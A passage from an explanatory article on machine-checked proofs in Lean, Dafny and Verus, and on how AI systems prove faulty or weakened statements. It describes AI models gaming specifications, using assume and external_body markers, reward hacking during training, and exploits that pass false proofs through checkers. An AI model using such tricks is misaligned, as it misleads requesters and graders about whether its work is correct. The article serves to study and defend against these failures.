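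More such cases are likely because AI systems now translate many of the problems too. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of 492 machine-translated conjectures about integer sequences, warns that some are probably mistranslated.

### Is it cheating to prove what you were given?

Alexeev sees these results mainly as a service to mathematics. Finding a typing error is modestly useful, and finding a missing hypothesis can correct the published record. He thinks provers may help most when they show that mathematicians have overlooked an easy solution, because mathematicians can then concentrate on the hard part. AlphaProof's counterexamples have often led people to revise the statements of Erdős problems. Partly because of these revisions, none of the current formal solutions on Bloom's site in December 2025 came from AlphaProof.

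The objection is to how people report the results. Harmonic's news page claimed that Aristotle had solved and verified multiple open Erdős problems that "had been unsolved for decades". The mathematician John Baez took this to mean three problems, and pointed out that on one of them, problem 480, Aristotle had only exploited a formalisation error. The other two were apparently problems 124 and 481. David Klarner had solved problem 481 in 1982, but people found his paper only after Aristotle's proof. The easy version of problem 124 had been open since 1997, but Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve it.

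Both sides can be right, because one is judging the proof and the other the announcement. A prover that received a faulty statement and no other instructions isn't to blame for proving it. But the person who announces a solution should say which statement was proved, since readers will assume it is the famous problem. A truthful announcement about problem 124 would have said that Aristotle had proved an easier version that Erdős published in 1997.

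Proving a wrong formal statement is harder to excuse if the prover also wrote the statement. The personal write-up *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) describes a test in which Aristotle was given 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook to translate and prove. It produced a complete proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements had the right meaning. These figures come from one person's evaluation, but they fit Tao's warning that the risk of proving a claim on a technicality is greatest when AI also writes the statement.

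### What a blameless prover would do

In February 2026 Mark Ettinger, who describes himself as far from a Lean expert, asked Aristotle to prove a theorem about special relativity. His own proof had taken several pages of code, and Aristotle's took about ten lines. When he reported this in his discussion thread *Aristotle and axioms*, Yury Kudryashov warned him that a surprisingly short proof probably means either that Mathlib already contains the main part, or that the user forgot an assumption such as n > 0 and Aristotle exploited the gap. Within an hour Aaron Liu had found a typing error in Ettinger's assumptions that made inertial observers impossible. Ettinger's three theorems were all vacuous because they were about such observers.

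Aristotle could have reported this along with the proofs. Length alone is a weak signal, since the proof for problem 124 was short and perfectly genuine. A prover can do better by looking at what its proof uses. If the argument still works when `False` replaces the conclusion, the hypotheses contradict each other. In the FormalMath example above, the same line proves

```lean
theorem no_such_sequence (a : ℕ → ℕ)
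    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : False :=
  absurd (ha 0) (by simp)
```

A prover that submits this theorem gives the requester a fault report that Lean can check. An ordinary proof by contradiction would no longer work after the change, because it relies on assuming that the conclusion is false. For a disproof, the prover could point out that its counterexample depends on a zero or a junk value. It could also list any hypotheses that the proof never used.

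Evaluators would have to count such reports separately. In Nguyễn's thread, Joseph Myers suggested running AI systems on everything in Formal Conjectures and publishing separate lists of the successes, the failures, and the problems where the AI exposed a misformalised statement. During training, a checked proof that the hypotheses are contradictory could receive the same reward as a proof of the theorem.

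None of this helps when the formal statement leaves out part of the question. A proof of the 1983 inequality has a normal length, uses its hypotheses and involves no junk values. Only someone who compares the Lean statement with the original problem will notice that the second half is missing.

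## How can people confirm that a formal statement means what was intended?

Compiling a Lean file can't reveal whether its theorem is the one the requester intended. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that is asked to state that there are infinitely many odd numbers and mistakenly states that there are infinitely many primes. Lean will accept a proof, because the theorem is true. It can't check the theorem against the request, which is in the requester's head or at best in a comment that Lean ignores. The requester could write the intended meaning in Lean too and have Lean compare the two versions, but then someone has to confirm that the second version is right.

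The same paper claims that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem". A text can mention an object without showing that it exists, such as the smallest n for which some equation has no solution. A translator that always either translates faithfully or declines must determine whether such an n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this for all polynomial equations, even one that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. But this rules out only a translator that always answers and never errs. A real translator can ask the author or add the existence of n as an explicit hypothesis, and most mathematical statements don't raise the problem. People can still use methods that find many mistakes but aren't guaranteed to find them all.

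### Reading the statement and its definitions

The most direct method is to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses, the definitions those use, and so on down to ones the reader already trusts. Authors can make this much easier. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a formal proof of a famous theorem about Fourier series. The team put the main theorems and every definition needed to state them, beyond those in Mathlib, into one file of 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the whole project. The comparator confirms that the project proves what that file states, so a reader can learn what the team proved without reading the rest.

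Readers should check the types in a formal statement as well as its wording. In the discussion that Buhai started, Philippe Duchon warned that Lean may treat a constant as a natural number even though the author never specified that type, which changes how subtraction works.

Even experts overlook such things. *ReForm* (2025), a paper on training models to translate mathematics into Lean, reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's. Some of these may be disagreements rather than errors, since auditors also make mistakes, as with the ProofNet exercise that didn't need its "missing" hypothesis. Research papers are even harder to check. In the discussion of standards that Rute started, Timothy Chow said that an average referee would find it very hard to make sure that a Lean theorem matches the theorem in a preprint, even with a cooperative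 author.

A review also goes out of date when someone edits a definition. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that records each reviewer's decision and asks for a new review if the statement, or any definition it depends on, changes. In a test on 229 real edits to Mathlib files, which treated all 12,898 theorems in those files as already reviewed, the tool asked for 118 new reviews. In 78 of these cases, the text of the theorem's statement had not changed, so a reviewer who checked only the statements would have missed them. One edit accounted for 27 of the 78. It replaced a definition with a provably equal one, but the tool's automatic comparison couldn't establish that they were equal, so it asked for new reviews.

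### Using a library's definitions

A formal statement that uses Mathlib's definitions leaves less for others to read, because reviewers have already examined those definitions. About a quarter of the 170 lines in the Carleson file are basic definitions that the team expects to move into Mathlib. Open problems often need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. In Rute's discussion, Joseph Myers pointed out that Formal Conjectures had more than 4,000 lines of supporting files meant for Mathlib.

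A statement built from good definitions can still be wrong. The mistaken theorem about primes could use only Mathlib's definitions, and so could most of the benchmark problems that were wrong because of subtraction or a missing hypothesis.

### Testing a definition with lemmas

An author can test a new definition by proving facts that should follow from it. The definition should include the standard examples, exclude the standard non-examples, and agree with any other definition of the same idea.

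In the solution to Putnam B3, the smallest positive exponent k for which 7 divides 135ᵏ − 1 was 3. Mathematicians call this exponent the *order* of 135 modulo 7. Here is a plausible way to define it in Lean:

```lean
noncomputable def order (b m : ℕ) : ℕ := sInf {k : ℕ | m ∣ b ^ k - 1}
```

For a set of natural numbers, `sInf` gives the smallest element. (`noncomputable` tells Lean not to expect a program that calculates the answer.) With this definition, an author can state a fact like the one that the B3 solution took from Euler's theorem:

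```lean
theorem order_lt (b m : ℕ) (hm : 1 < m) (h : b.Coprime m) : order b m < m
```

This looks right, and an AI prover would prove it in a line or two. One test lemma shows that something is wrong:

```lean
theorem order_test : order 135 7 = 3
```

Nobody can prove the test lemma, because in Lean `order 135 7` is 0. The definition left out the requirement that the exponent be positive. Since b⁰ − 1 = 0 and every number divides 0, the exponent 0 always qualifies, so `order` is 0 for every b and m. The theorem `order_lt` therefore means only that 0 is less than m.

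A different test might not have revealed the mistake. For example, checking that `m` divides `b ^ (order b m) - 1` would succeed, because the exponent is 0 and `m` divides `b ^ 0 - 1 = 0`. Checking a concrete value worked out by hand is more revealing here.

Adding the condition `0 < k` to the set makes the test lemma true, but the definition still has a fault. An attempt to prove that it always agrees with `orderOf`, Mathlib's own definition of order, fails at b = 0. No positive power of 0 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7, so Mathlib gives the order as 0, its default when no such power exists. The new definition gives 1, because in Lean's natural numbers 0¹ − 1 is 0, which 7 divides.

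`sInf` also has a default value, returning 0 for an empty set. Bastounis and colleagues show how this can hide the fact that an object doesn't exist. In their example, a text refers to the least natural number n that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because n = n + 0. If a translator writes the definition with `sInf`, n becomes 0, and Lean accepts a routine piece of algebra about 1/(n + 1) even though the original definition picks out no number. Checking whether n has its defining property is enough to expose the problem, because 0 = 0 + 0 and so 0 fails the check.

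For advanced definitions, even one example may be hard to construct. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with a Lean formalisation, considers the danger that no manifold satisfies its definitions, which would make its main theorems vacuous. The formalisation at first assumed some published results, and the project then replaced these assumptions with formal proofs one by one. The paper argues that a wrong definition would have to support a massive amount of normal-looking mathematics without the language model noticing anything odd. This is reasonable evidence that the definitions are right, and it gets stronger as the amount of mathematics grows. But proving that a single manifold satisfies the definitions would address the danger of vacuity more directly.

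### Trying to refute the statement

People can also use Lean to look for flaws in the statement. Like the static checkers in the benchmark audit, Che and colleagues' tool searches for counterexamples and tries to derive `False` from the hypotheses. It also tests the effect of removing each hypothesis in turn.

The running example is a function `clamp lo hi x`, which moves an integer x into the interval from lo to hi. One theorem says that if lo ≤ hi, the result is at most hi. This hypothesis is necessary, because the tool finds a counterexample when it is removed. With lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1, the result is 1, which is more than hi. Another theorem says that the result is at least lo, again assuming lo ≤ hi. The reviewer rejects this formal statement because the original proof still works without the hypothesis and the English version has no such hypothesis.

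Che and colleagues ran these tests on 1,527 statements, mostly machine translations of undergraduate exercises, that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. The tests found counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses in 47, and people had labelled 45 of these unfaithful. The other two translate the same number theory exercise and are false for n = 0, so their labels were probably too lenient. Counting unnecessary hypotheses as faults raised the total to 85, including ten that people had labelled faithful.

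A failure on these tests is therefore worth taking seriously, but a pass is very weak evidence that a statement is faithful, because the tests found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of those they missed were true and consistent but didn't say what was intended.

### Translating back into English

Someone who doesn't read Lean can ask a language model to translate the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original claim. The translator should not see the original, because it may influence the translation. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), an audit of textbook mathematics in Lean, uses one model to translate from the Lean alone and another to judge whether the translation implies the textbook's claim. If it doesn't, the Lean statement is probably missing part of the claim.

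Translating the formal statement into English works best for catching visible differences, such as a missing condition or a quantifier in the wrong place. It can miss a definition that doesn't match its name. The audit's records pair each textbook statement with the opening lines of the Lean declaration. From those lines alone, a model would probably translate `order b m < m` as "the order of b modulo m is less than m", and the wrong definition of `order` would go unnoticed. The model therefore needs the definitions as well as the theorem. Its translation can also hide an oddity in the Lean or introduce a mistake.

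### Asking a language model to judge

AI systems now produce far more formal statements than people can read, and many of them are wrong. Che and colleagues cite *Beyond Compilation* (2026), in which an agent using GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level statements into Lean. 87.2% of the translations compiled, but only 57.7% had the right meaning, so about a third of those that compiled were wrong.

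Developers use another model to compare the English statement with its Lean translation. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes a careful version of this check, in which the judge model first copies out the original's conditions and conclusions as separate items. It then judges the translation three times, and two votes of "unfaithful" are enough to reject it.

ReForm tests such judges on 859 expert-labelled items and reports an error rate of about 14%. Che and colleagues found a similar rate for Qwen3.5-122B, which misjudged about 15.5% of 1,487 statements. Their figures imply that it passed 581 statements, of which about 116, or one in five, were unfaithful. This share was high partly because most of the statements in the set were unfaithful. In a set with more faithful statements, a smaller share of the passed statements would be unfaithful, but a larger share of the rejected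 ones would be faithful.

The judge did much worse on harder material. It flagged 78 of 143 graduate-level statements as unfaithful, but only 40 of those were. *MathAtlas* (2026) found a similar problem with CriticLean, a model trained for this task, which did well on two older test sets but was notably less accurate on a new one. GPT-5.2 with a tailored prompt did 5% to 6% better on the new set and worse on the old ones, possibly because its prompt contained examples from the same source as the new set.

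Judges also make characteristic mistakes. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), a study of logic problems, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected some translations that differed only in wording, such as "neither A nor B" in place of "not A and not B". It also missed six subtle errors, including some in which the translation had swapped one property for another. Published figures may also overstate judges' accuracy. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* notes that its team finalized the judge's prompt after measuring how well the judge agreed with people.

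Using several models to check a formal statement doesn't guarantee that one will notice an error in its meaning. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 declarations, and had relied mainly on AI systems to check that the translations had the right meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined one of the books. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the book's target statements were done, but McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. This is one reader's judgment of one book, though other Lean users made similar complaints.

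Some developers also use a judge during training. LongCat's pipeline, for example, has a model that discards translations that change the meaning. The prover then trains on any bad translations the judge misses. If a developer rewards a translator for passing the judge, the translator may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, just as provers learned to exploit the checker's.

### Tao's two warnings

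In February 2026, ten research problems set as a challenge for AI systems were about to get their official solutions. Tao expected many claims of AI proofs, some of them dubious, and posted advice on how to judge them. He wrote that a Lean formalisation can provide extremely high confidence when people use it correctly. But if an AI system wrote the Lean code without supervision from an expert, the resulting "Lean certificate" may be unsatisfactory or even worthless. He listed these reasons, without claiming that the list was complete:

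1. The proof adds axioms beyond the standard three, or relies on malicious metaprogramming.
2. The formal statement contains a subtle error that lets the claim be proved on a technicality, a particular risk when AI wrote the statement too.

Software can handle most of the first item, but the second needs the methods above. Both concern whether the theorem in the Lean file is the one its author claims to have proved. Seven months later, a much more prominent certificate raised a problem that isn't on the list.

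### The Navier–Stokes certificate

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that it can. The announcement came with a written proof and a Lean formalisation. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness.

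On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues published their comparison of the Lean code with the paper. They found that the code did not correspond to the paper, and gave two detailed examples.

Lemma 8.6 of the paper solves for a function whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is a given smooth function F. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both proofs treat F as a sum of waves, and each controlled derivative of F provides a factor of 1/|k| in the bound on the size of the wave with frequency k. Taking m derivatives of the solution uses up m of these factors, and solving the equation uses up one more. This leaves the paper with 1/|k|³, which has a finite sum over all the two-dimensional frequencies. The Lean proof keeps a fourth factor, so it needs an extra derivative, and its weaker result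 doesn't establish the paper's bound.

The other example is an estimate for the pressure, used to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The paper's proof cites a published theorem from harmonic analysis, but the Lean proof uses a simpler fact instead. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and not just at almost every moment.

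The study does not claim that the written proof is wrong. It covers only two passages of a long paper in detail because checking each by hand took a long time. OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra identified each mismatch in about three minutes, but the prompts told it where to look and that the researchers were suspicious.

An AI system that is asked to formalise a written proof can easily produce Lean code that doesn't match it. The system revises the code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process tests whether the code still follows the text. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the false factorisation gives −1, but the original expression equals 1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x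 + 1), so Lean confirmed the claim even though the written proof was wrong.

Hansen believes that the Navier–Stokes code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. These views are compatible. If the main theorem in Lean has the right meaning and the check was sound, then the theorem is true regardless of what is in the paper. But the check covers only the Lean proof, so it supports the paper's conclusion but not the steps that lead there. A mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere can't cite the Lean code for it.

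The study calls both cases "mistranslation", which seems harsh for the pressure estimate, where the method of proof changed. OpenAI's repository describes the code as formalising the "results" in the paper. A new proof of the same result would fit that description, though a weaker lemma fits it less well.

The distinction matters most to people trying to learn from the paper. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very difficult to read. A reader who gets stuck on a step can't tell whether it is wrong or just badly explained, and the Lean code may not help if it proves the result a different way.

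Authors can reduce this problem by linking each numbered result in the paper to its Lean counterpart, as some formalisation projects already do. Readers can then compare the statements one at a time, although the proofs may still differ. A model could instead write a new paper from the Lean proof, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would then have to check that translation too.

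## Does the same thing happen when software is proved correct?

Machine-checked proofs can also be about software. A programmer writes down what a program should do, and a checker confirms that it does so for every possible input, not just for the inputs in a test. Recent AI work of this kind uses Lean and two other tools. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for programs written in Rust. This Dafny method adds up the numbers from 1 to n:

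```dafny
method SumTo(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n && 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

*Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) divides a Verus program into code, specification and proof hints, and a Dafny program has the same three parts. The specification here is the `ensures` line, a *postcondition* that the result must satisfy. A specification can also have *preconditions*, marked `requires`, which the input must satisfy. The proof hint is the `invariant` line, a claim that holds whenever the program reaches the top of the loop. Dafny checks that the invariant is true at the start, when both sides of the equation are 0, and that each pass through the loop keeps it true. When the loop ends, i equals n, so the invariant implies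 the postcondition. An automatic solver does the algebra.

In mathematics, the person who wants a proof usually supplies the statement. Someone who wants software may supply only a sentence in English and leave the model to write the code, the specification and the proof. The model can then weaken any of the three.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks for a verified sorting function and gets this:

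```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires that no element of the output be larger than a later one. Given [3, 1, 3], the method returns []. An empty list satisfies the postcondition because it has no two elements to compare, so Dafny reports no errors.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input isn't enough, because the method could return three zeros. If every number in the output must also occur in the input, [3, 3, 3] still passes. The missing condition is that the output contains the same elements the same number of times:

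```dafny
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

Now the only acceptable result is [1, 3, 3], and the model has to write a real sorting algorithm.

An AI system can still avoid the work by adding a precondition. A method that requires its input to be sorted already can return the input unchanged and satisfy both postconditions. VeruSyn, a system that generates training data for Verus, rejects programs that move a postcondition into a precondition, according to *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026). A precondition that no input can satisfy, such as `requires |a| < 0`, lets any code pass, because a contradiction proves anything. Other Dafny code that calls such a method fails verification. But Dafny can also compile programs to Python or Java, as *AxDafny* (2026) notes, and a Python programmer who calls the method doesn't have to prove that the precondition holds.

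The postcondition can also be one that every program meets, such as `ensures true`. Or it can repeat the code:

```dafny
function Mean(x: int, y: int): int { x + y / 2 }

method Average(x: int, y: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m == Mean(x, y)
{
  m := x + y / 2;
}
```

Both formulas lack the same pair of brackets, so the verified average of 4 and 6 is 7. Repetition can be useful, since a slow and obvious definition can be an excellent specification for a fast and complicated program. But here neither version is simpler, so comparing them adds nothing.

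An endless loop is another way to cheat, because a postcondition describes what a program returns, and a program that never returns can't violate it. VeruSyn also rejects programs that use such loops to avoid verifying the code that follows.

Software has one advantage over mathematics here because people can run it. A single test with [3, 1, 3] exposes the empty list, and a test with 4 and 6 exposes the wrong average. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) include such tests with some of the Lean problems in *A benchmark for vericoding*, a large test set for AI-written verified software. They keep the tests from the model, which could otherwise write a program that does little more than pass them.

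### Assumed facts and trusted code

A model can also skip the proof without changing the specification. In Verus, `assume(P)` makes the verifier accept P without checking it. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a language model wrote a function that reports whether every number in a list is below some threshold. The function's loop returns "false" if it finds a number that is too large. After the loop, the model added an `assume` statement saying that every number was below the threshold, which is what it had to prove.

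This program happens to be correct because the loop examines every number, and the proof lacks only a loop invariant. But the `assume` makes the verification worthless, since the verifier would also have accepted the program if the loop had skipped the last number.

The Verus marker `external_body` makes the verifier assume a function's postcondition without checking its code. *TLA-Verus* (2026) gives the example of an empty lemma with this marker and the postcondition `false`. Any proof that calls the lemma can then establish anything, while Verus still reports "0 errors". In Dafny, the attribute `{:verify false}` turns off checking for a piece of code.

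In Lean, the counterparts of `assume` are axioms and `sorry`. Trusted code has a different counterpart, the `implemented_by` annotation that caused trouble for `native_decide`:

```lean
def quick (a : List Nat) : List Nat := []

@[implemented_by quick]
def sort (a : List Nat) : List Nat := a.mergeSort
```

A proof that `sort` works applies to the definition in the last line, which uses the library's sorting function, but the compiled program runs `quick`, which returns an empty list. `#print axioms` doesn't reveal the substitution because it adds no axioms to the proof.

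A grader can't ban all such markers, because real projects need them, for example to call outside code that nobody has verified. Every problem in *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) uses them so that Verus checks only the function the model has to prove. *TLA-Verus* therefore rejects only markers that the submission adds to the original task.

A search for `assume` and `admit` won't find all the new ones. *TLA-Verus* checks for patterns such as a line that imports `admit` under the name `shh` and a macro that expands to `assume(false)`. A list of forbidden phrases can also be too broad. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* includes `assert(false)` in its list, but Verus has to prove an assertion, and `assert(false)` is a normal way to finish a proof by contradiction. Yang and colleagues print an accepted proof by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that uses it this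 way.

The grader also has to check that the model hasn't changed the program. Models often rewrite the whole file when they add proof hints, and *DafnyPro* (2026) shows a case where the rewrite gives a variable a different starting value. The proof is then about a different program from the one the user submitted. DafnyPro uses Dafny's own parser to remove the added hints, then requires the rest to be identical to the original. *DafnyPro* reports that earlier, improvised comparisons missed some changes.

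### How many successes were real?

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Their script checked for known tricks, such as `assume(false)`, `sorry` and altered postconditions, and returned any it found to the model as errors. The share of problems solved by at least one model was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

The team then read up to five randomly chosen successes from each source of problems in each language. They found no further cheating by the models, but about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language or from English. So roughly a quarter of these successes solved a different problem from the one intended. That share is only a rough guide to the whole benchmark, because small sources counted as much as large ones.

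The models saw the formal specification but no English description, so a trivial program was a correct response to a trivial specification. The team also anticipated a trick that didn't occur. A model fills in several separate blocks of a file, so it could comment out the specification between two blocks by opening a comment in one and closing it in the later one.

Tests show more clearly what models can prove when the specifications are fixed and written by people. Yang and colleagues took 849 functions from eight verified systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator, and removed the proofs. They told the models not to cheat and supplied a checker that detects changes to the task. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 797 of the functions, or 94%. But each problem had an average of 498 lines of specification, which is a lot to read for someone checking whether a new specification is right.

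Training can push a model towards whichever specifications are weak. For an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write Dafny code for programming problems. The reward required the preconditions and postconditions to stay the same and rejected `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. On problems not used in training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

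Tan then inspected the model's answers to five of these problems over the course of training. Many of the answers that passed were short, and they changed less and less as training went on. In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the specification asked only for a result of at least 0, and the model's program was

```dafny
result := 0;
```

Another problem was to find the remaining area of a farm. Its specification included a function that calculated the area as ab − a − b + 1, and the model's program just called that function.

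Tan calls both cases "specification hacking", but the first is worse because the program is useless. The second program gives the right answer if the specification is right, so a customer would have no reason to complain. The second case is still a problem for training, because the model earns a full reward without learning to write an algorithm. Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent this by using *ghost functions*, which exist only for the proof and can't be called by the running program, but a model can still copy the formula.

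To fix this, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score all 2,334 Dafny problems in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, how well the specification matched the intended task, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Filtering on these scores left 1,149 problems. The filter kept 196 of the 677 problems (29%) from APPS, which supplied the first training run, and 58% of the others. It also removed very easy problems, so these figures don't measure how many specifications were faulty.

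| Average reward on held-out problems | Before training | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Filtered problems | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |

Hacking doesn't explain the whole difference between the two runs. The filtered problems were harder by design, and the model had to answer in a different format. The rewards aren't success rates, because a program that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit. Since Tan inspected only five problems, nobody knows how much of the 0.581 reward came from weak specifications.

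In a later run, Tan trained a larger model that could revise each program up to three times after seeing Dafny's error messages. On the filtered problems, the share that passed verification rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. So training still helped after the filter had removed many of the easy rewards, although 31.1% is much less impressive than 0.581 had seemed.

### When the model writes the specification too

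Checking that the specification hasn't changed doesn't help when the model wrote it. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports on an AI agent that verified several Rust programs against one shared specification. Weakened specifications were a central difficulty. Some were hidden by `assume` statements or by lemmas that Verus reported as verified even though they relied on unverified functions.

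If a trusted specification exists, a trainer can compare the model's version with it. *Re:Form* (2025) rewards a model for writing a specification at least as strong as a reference. This usually means that the specification accepts every input the reference accepts and guarantees at least as much about the result. The empty-list specification fails because it guarantees only that the output is sorted. The version that requires sorted input fails because it accepts too few inputs. However, *Re:Form* takes its reference specifications from Claude, so the comparison can't be more reliable than those specifications.

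A model can write a weak specification without trying to cheat. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptography company Succinct, describes a Lean project in which the team never caught Claude adding axioms or taking shortcuts. When a mistake in the definitions made a theorem too weak, Claude proved the stronger version from the paper being formalised. But Claude had also written some of the faulty definitions. A security proof has to cover every possible attacker, and Claude defined attackers who knew less than a real one would. Succinct now recommends writing the definitions and statements by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues likewise warn in *VEIL*, the company's guide to auditing a Lean formalisation written mainly by Claude, that people must compare the Lean statements with the paper.

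A second requirement can block the trivial solution. *zk.golf* (Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen, 2026) announced a competition that the security company zkSecurity opened in July 2026, with instructions for both people and AI agents. The entries are circuits for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. A circuit here is a system of equations that represents the calculation, and smaller circuits score better. Each entry needs a Lean proof that the circuit is correct.

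One part of correctness is *soundness*, which means that every solution of the equations represents a correct calculation. If the competition required only soundness, the winning circuit would probably be the single equation 1 = 0. It has no solutions, so it is sound for every calculation but cannot represent any. The competition rules it out by also requiring *completeness*, which means that every correct calculation gives a solution.

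Soundness and completeness still depend on the assumptions about the inputs that the person setting each challenge includes, because the circuit has to work only when those assumptions hold. If the assumptions contradicted each other, no inputs could satisfy them, so any circuit would meet both requirements and 1 = 0 would pass again.

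## Can a false proof get past the checker itself?

In nearly every trick described so far, the checker worked as designed. The theorem it accepted was true as written, or rested on an assumption that Lean would list on request. The `apply?` fault was an exception, but that proof never reached the kernel. A false theorem can also pass because the checking software has a flaw. In 2026 people produced several such proofs, most with help from AI. One corrupted Lean's memory, another used compiled code that did not match its definition, and others relied on mistakes in the kernel.

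### Code that corrupts Lean's memory

A metaprogram in a Lean file runs in the same process as the kernel, so the two share memory. Without changing the kernel's code, the metaprogram can tamper with the data the kernel reads or with Lean's record of what the kernel has approved. lean4checker catches the crudest method, which is to add a theorem to that record without sending it to the kernel.

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presents a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that lean4checker does not catch and whose only listed axiom is `propext`. The kernel has fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers, which assumes that anything labelled a natural number really is one. Hanson's metaprogram built an object that was not a natural number, labelled it as one and passed it to the kernel. When the kernel compared this object with a certain large number N, the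 object came out as neither greater than N nor less than or equal to N. Every natural number is one or the other, so this is a contradiction, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from a contradiction.

SafeVerify, a community tool that compares a submission with a reference statement, also accepted the proof. Hanson thought that someone could in principle have used the proof to claim rewards on TheoremMarketplace, a site that offers bounties for Lean proofs, although the site was still using play money. The comparator rejected the proof. It writes the submitted definitions and proofs out as text and reads them back in before checking them. In the text, Hanson's object became an ordinary number a little over four billion, which is less than N.

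GasStationManager repaired SafeVerify within six hours. The trick needed definitions marked `unsafe`, which SafeVerify was supposed to reject, but the tool looked for them only after an earlier step had dropped them. Henrik Böving, one of the comparator's developers, expected other versions of the attack to work. Lean loads compiled files straight into memory, and he suspected that an attacker could craft one containing many kinds of malformed object, of which fake numbers were only the easiest.

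GasStationManager agreed that the comparator's approach was safer but still considered this a kernel bug, because built-in arithmetic should be robust. Böving replied that everyday Lean uses shortcuts for speed and is designed on the assumption that users mean well. His position seems more practical, because a tool that passes everything through text removes malformed objects of every sort, whereas a sturdier comparison of numbers would stop only this exploit.

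### Compiled code that disagrees with its definition

Proofs by `native_decide` are only as reliable as the compiled code they depend on. If a function's definition gives 4 for some input but the compiled version gives 5, someone can prove the first value in the ordinary way and the second with `native_decide`, and conclude that 4 = 5. In the discussion Rute (2025) started, *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, Robin Arnez defined a compiler bug as something that lets `native_decide` prove `False` when everything else is sound.

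The security company Trail of Bits found an example in September 2026 while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. If a program asks for one byte at a position astronomically far past the end of the string, the function's definition gives the empty string, but the compiled function returned the whole original string. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses the string "a truly marvelous proof". Lean's ordinary evaluation shows that the extracted part is empty, and compiled evaluation shows that it contains those words. Together they prove that the empty string equals a non-empty one. Fermat's Last Theorem again follows from the contradiction, and the editor puts blue check marks beside it.

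The developers merged a fix for the unsafe memory access about three hours after the report. They took five days to remove the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled function. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault.

The kernel worked correctly here, because the conclusion did follow from an axiom that contained the compiled answer. `#print axioms` lists the extra axiom, so a requester who permits only the three standard ones would have rejected this proof even before anyone knew about the bug. The same rule protects against undiscovered compiler faults, provided the axiom list is accurate.

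### Two kernel bugs in July 2026

The kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol was a missing check for *free variables*. A free variable is a symbol that depends on a context which is no longer there, such as the x in x + 1 when nothing specifies what x is. The kernel rejected free variables in the values of definitions and theorems, but not in the values of opaque constants. *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, plays down the danger because an attacker needs a metaprogram running beside the kernel, and such a metaprogram already has "blunter" ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect the comparator.

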